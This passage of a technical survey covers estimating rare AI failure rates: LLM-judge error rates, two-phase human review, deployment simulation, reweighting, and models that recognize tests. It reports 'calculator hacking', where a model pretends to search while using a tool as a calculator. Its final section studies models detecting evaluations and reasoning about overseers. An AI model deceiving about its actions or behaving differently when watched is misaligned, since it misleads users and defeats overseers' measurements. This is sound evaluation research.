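Here n is the number of outputs that the judge scores, n₁ the number of known failures used to measure its recall, and n₀ the number of known harmless outputs used to measure its false-alarm rate. The table shows the value of each number at which its term alone contributes a relative standard error of 10% in the example.

| What the tester measures | Number needed |
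|---|---|
| Share of outputs the judge flags | 1.2 billion judged outputs |
| False-alarm rate | 1.2 billion harmless outputs checked by people |
| Recall | 11 failures confirmed by people |

People could reach the same precision without the judge by checking 10 million random outputs. Measuring the judge's false-alarm rate accurately enough takes about 120 times as much human work as this direct measurement of the failure rate.

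Judges often save no human labels even when mistakes are common. Choi and colleagues had eight models check one another's answers to multiple-choice questions, for 56 pairings on each of two benchmarks. The judge reduced the number of human labels needed in 6 pairings on the text benchmark and in none on the benchmark with images. The comparison favored the judges because it left out the cost of running them and the work of finding enough right and wrong answers to calibrate them. In one pairing, the judge was right 84% of the time, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels as checking answers directly.

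Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, stabilize the estimate by restricting the judge's recall and false-alarm rate to ranges that the human labels support. This cut mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with rival methods, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence. If the ranges are wrong, the estimate has a bias that more data doesn't remove. They also show that a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate causes (1 − p)/p times as much bias as an equal error in recall, which is about 100,000 times as much in the example.

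### Using a judge on a different model

A judge's error rates can differ between models, so testers who measure them once and reuse them for every new model save work but risk wrong conclusions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a case study using a set of biology questions, in which one judge's recall minus its false-alarm rate was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. A comparison that assumed the same error rates for both models favored the wrong model with high confidence.

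Fiedler recommends checking that difference, s − f, before trusting a correction, because the variance of the corrected estimate is proportional to 1/(s − f)². This check isn't enough for rare failures. The judge in the example has a difference of 0.899, close to the maximum of 1, but if it wrongly flagged 0.11% of a new model's harmless answers instead of 0.10%, the corrected estimate would be 12 times the true rate.

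Low recall causes a different error. *Catching One in Five* (2026) estimates that an automatic judge of customer-transaction agents caught only about 18% to 22% of problem patterns, and in one set of results it flagged nothing. No correction can recover a rate from zero flags, and they support an upper limit only if the tester knows a minimum value for the recall. If recall is at least 20%, a million tests without a flag support an upper limit of 15 in a million, five times the usual rule-of-three limit.

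### Two-phase review

Human reviewers can contribute more by checking selected outputs than by calibrating the judge. In a two-phase design, the judge scores every output, and they then review some of the flagged outputs and a random sample of the unflagged ones. This is stratified sampling with flagged and unflagged outputs as the groups, so the judge's errors don't bias the estimate.

Neyman allocation is the best way to divide the human budget between flagged and unflagged outputs. In the example, the standard deviation of a human verdict is 0.094 for a flagged output and 0.001 for an unflagged one, so a flagged output should be 94 times as likely to get a review. Unflagged outputs still get 91% of the reviews because there are so many more of them.

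The table compares the human work needed for a relative standard error of 10%, assuming that the judge can score unlimited outputs. The last row also assumes that the judge gives a graded score and that the most suspicious 1% of unflagged outputs contain 90% of the missed failures.

| How people choose outputs to review | Human reviews |
|---|---|
| At random, ignoring the judge | 10 million |
| At random, then combining their verdicts with the judge's | 9.9 million |
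| Flagged and unflagged groups | 1.2 million |
| Flagged, borderline and other groups | 250,000 |

The second row uses the design from *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026), which can save many more human reviews when the judge predicts human ratings well. If the judge explains 70% of the variance in those ratings and scores 2,000 outputs, 65 human reviews are as informative as 200 without the judge. However many outputs the judge scores, people must still do at least 30% of the 200 reviews, because the judge leaves 30% of the variance unexplained. The judge in the rare-failure example explains only 0.8% of the variance because nearly all its flags are false, so nearly all of the saving in the last two rows comes from choosing which outputs people review.

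Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, learn which outputs to send for human review as results arrive. Their method estimates the standard deviation of the human verdict on each output and sets the chance of review in proportion to it, with a minimum chance for every output. It combines the verdicts with inverse-probability weights and reports a confidence sequence. On a public set of human preferences between chatbot answers, it needed about 870 human labels to produce an interval 0.10 wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method. That width is 10,000 times the failure rate in the example.

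A realistic budget leaves most of the uncertainty in the unflagged group. Suppose the judge scores 10 million outputs and people can review 20,000. They can check all 10,090 flagged outputs and find about 90 real failures, which puts the rate of caught failures at about 9 in a million, with a relative error of about 11%. The other 9,910 reviews go to unflagged outputs and have a 99% chance of finding no failures, in which case they only limit the rate of missed failures to about 300 in a million. Showing that the judge misses few failures therefore takes far more reviews than removing its false alarms.

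### Forecasting a deployment from real conversations

Even a perfect judge measures the failure rate only for the prompts in the test. RARETRAP's synthetic prompts, for example, can give a precise rate that has no known relation to the rate in deployment. Williams and colleagues avoided most of this problem by simulating deployment with real ChatGPT conversations, sampled at random from an earlier model's traffic. They used the same automatic judges before and after release.

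They tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. For the nine kinds of disallowed content, they compared the simulation's forecasts with those from a set of difficult prompts that OpenAI already used. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no better on average than assuming the previous model's rates would continue.

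OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while pretending to search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. The researchers traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated software environment and the real one. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

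These comparisons test whether the simulation predicts the judges' verdicts, not whether the verdicts are correct. If a judge wrongly flags 10 in every 100,000 harmless replies both before and after release, the forecast and the outcome will agree even if the true rate is far lower. Several of the measured rates were below 10 in 100,000, so these false alarms could account for all the flags in those categories.

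OpenAI says the simulation also can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At 2.5 billion messages a day, behavior at that limit would occur 12,500 times. Williams and colleagues suggest extending the method to rarer behavior by sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the selection.

### Reweighting toward current traffic

A tester whose prompts come from an older or different source can reweight the results to match current traffic. Suppose 1% of last year's requests were agent tasks, with a failure rate of one in 10,000, and the rest had a failure rate of one in a million. The overall rate was about 2 in a million. If agent tasks now make up 20% of requests, the overall rate is about 21 in a million. The tester can correct for the change by giving each old agent task about 20 times its original weight.

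Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. Ten million old requests include about 100,000 agent tasks and 10 failures among them, so the reweighted estimate has a relative error of about 30%. With ten million current requests, the error would be about 7%. Dobi and colleagues found a similar loss of precision when they simulated samples that favored risky content. Moderate weighting narrowed the confidence interval by 46%, but very strong weighting made it 2.9 times wider than moderate weighting did.

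Reweighting can't account for kinds of requests that the old traffic lacked, such as those that use a new tool, because there are no results to reweight. It also fails if requests within a group have changed in ways the tester's categories don't capture. This year's agent tasks might fail more often because they run longer or give the model more permissions. Multiplying last year's results by 20 would then give the right share of agent tasks but the wrong failure rate for them.

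Outside auditors usually have to work with public conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 and compared the results with later rates in real traffic. The estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. That is accurate enough to separate common from uncommon misbehavior, but a failure with a rate of one in 100,000 would appear only once, on average, in a sample of this size.

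### Models that recognize tests

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured signs of this in GPT-5.2 by asking separate copies of the model to classify complete conversations as tests or real use. They also used automatic monitors to search the model's reasoning for signs that it was considering a test or its overseers.

| Measure | Traditional tests | Real traffic |
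|---|---|---|
| Separate copy classifies the conversation as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| Model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Model's reasoning considers how overseers will assess it | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |

For replayed conversations, the first figure was 5.1%, and the other two were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real traffic. The first measure shows that a model can recognize tests when asked, not that it does so unprompted or behaves differently as a result. The monitors judged that such reasoning affected the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in replayed conversations, but an experiment that changed only whether the model believes it is in a test would provide stronger evidence.

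If recognition does change behavior, no division of the test budget can remove the bias. Let q_test(x) be the probability of failure when prompt x appears in a test, and q_use(x) the probability when it appears in real use. Every test result comes from q_test. Even with perfect weights, the bias is therefore

Σ D(x)[q_test(x) − q_use(x)]

where D(x) is the prompt's share of real traffic. The proposal, the number of tests and the stopping rule don't appear in this expression. Suppose a model fails a tenth as often when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 99% of tests but never mistakes real use for one. The estimate will then be about nine times too low.

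The tester has to change the tests. If a replayed conversation gives the model exactly the same input as real use, the model has no basis for behaving differently. Exact replay is harder for agents, because their inputs include tool responses. Williams and colleagues used another language model to imitate those tools for coding agents. With a basic version of the imitator, a model shown one real and one simulated run mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the imitator also had the original run, the code, and records of earlier tool responses, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

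Adaptive designs might make the model more likely to recognize that it is being tested. A search that changes prompts one token at a time, or generates them from a surrogate's predictions, can produce text that no user would write. If the model recognizes that text as a test and behaves more carefully, the search will record few failures there and may move its remaining tests away from a dangerous region. This is a hypothesis, since Williams and colleagues compared traditional tests with real traffic, not adaptive with random selection. A tester could check it by running the same test detector on adaptively and randomly selected prompts. The risk should be smaller when the design only chooses among logged conversations and replays them unchanged, because selection then changes how often each conversation appears but not its text.
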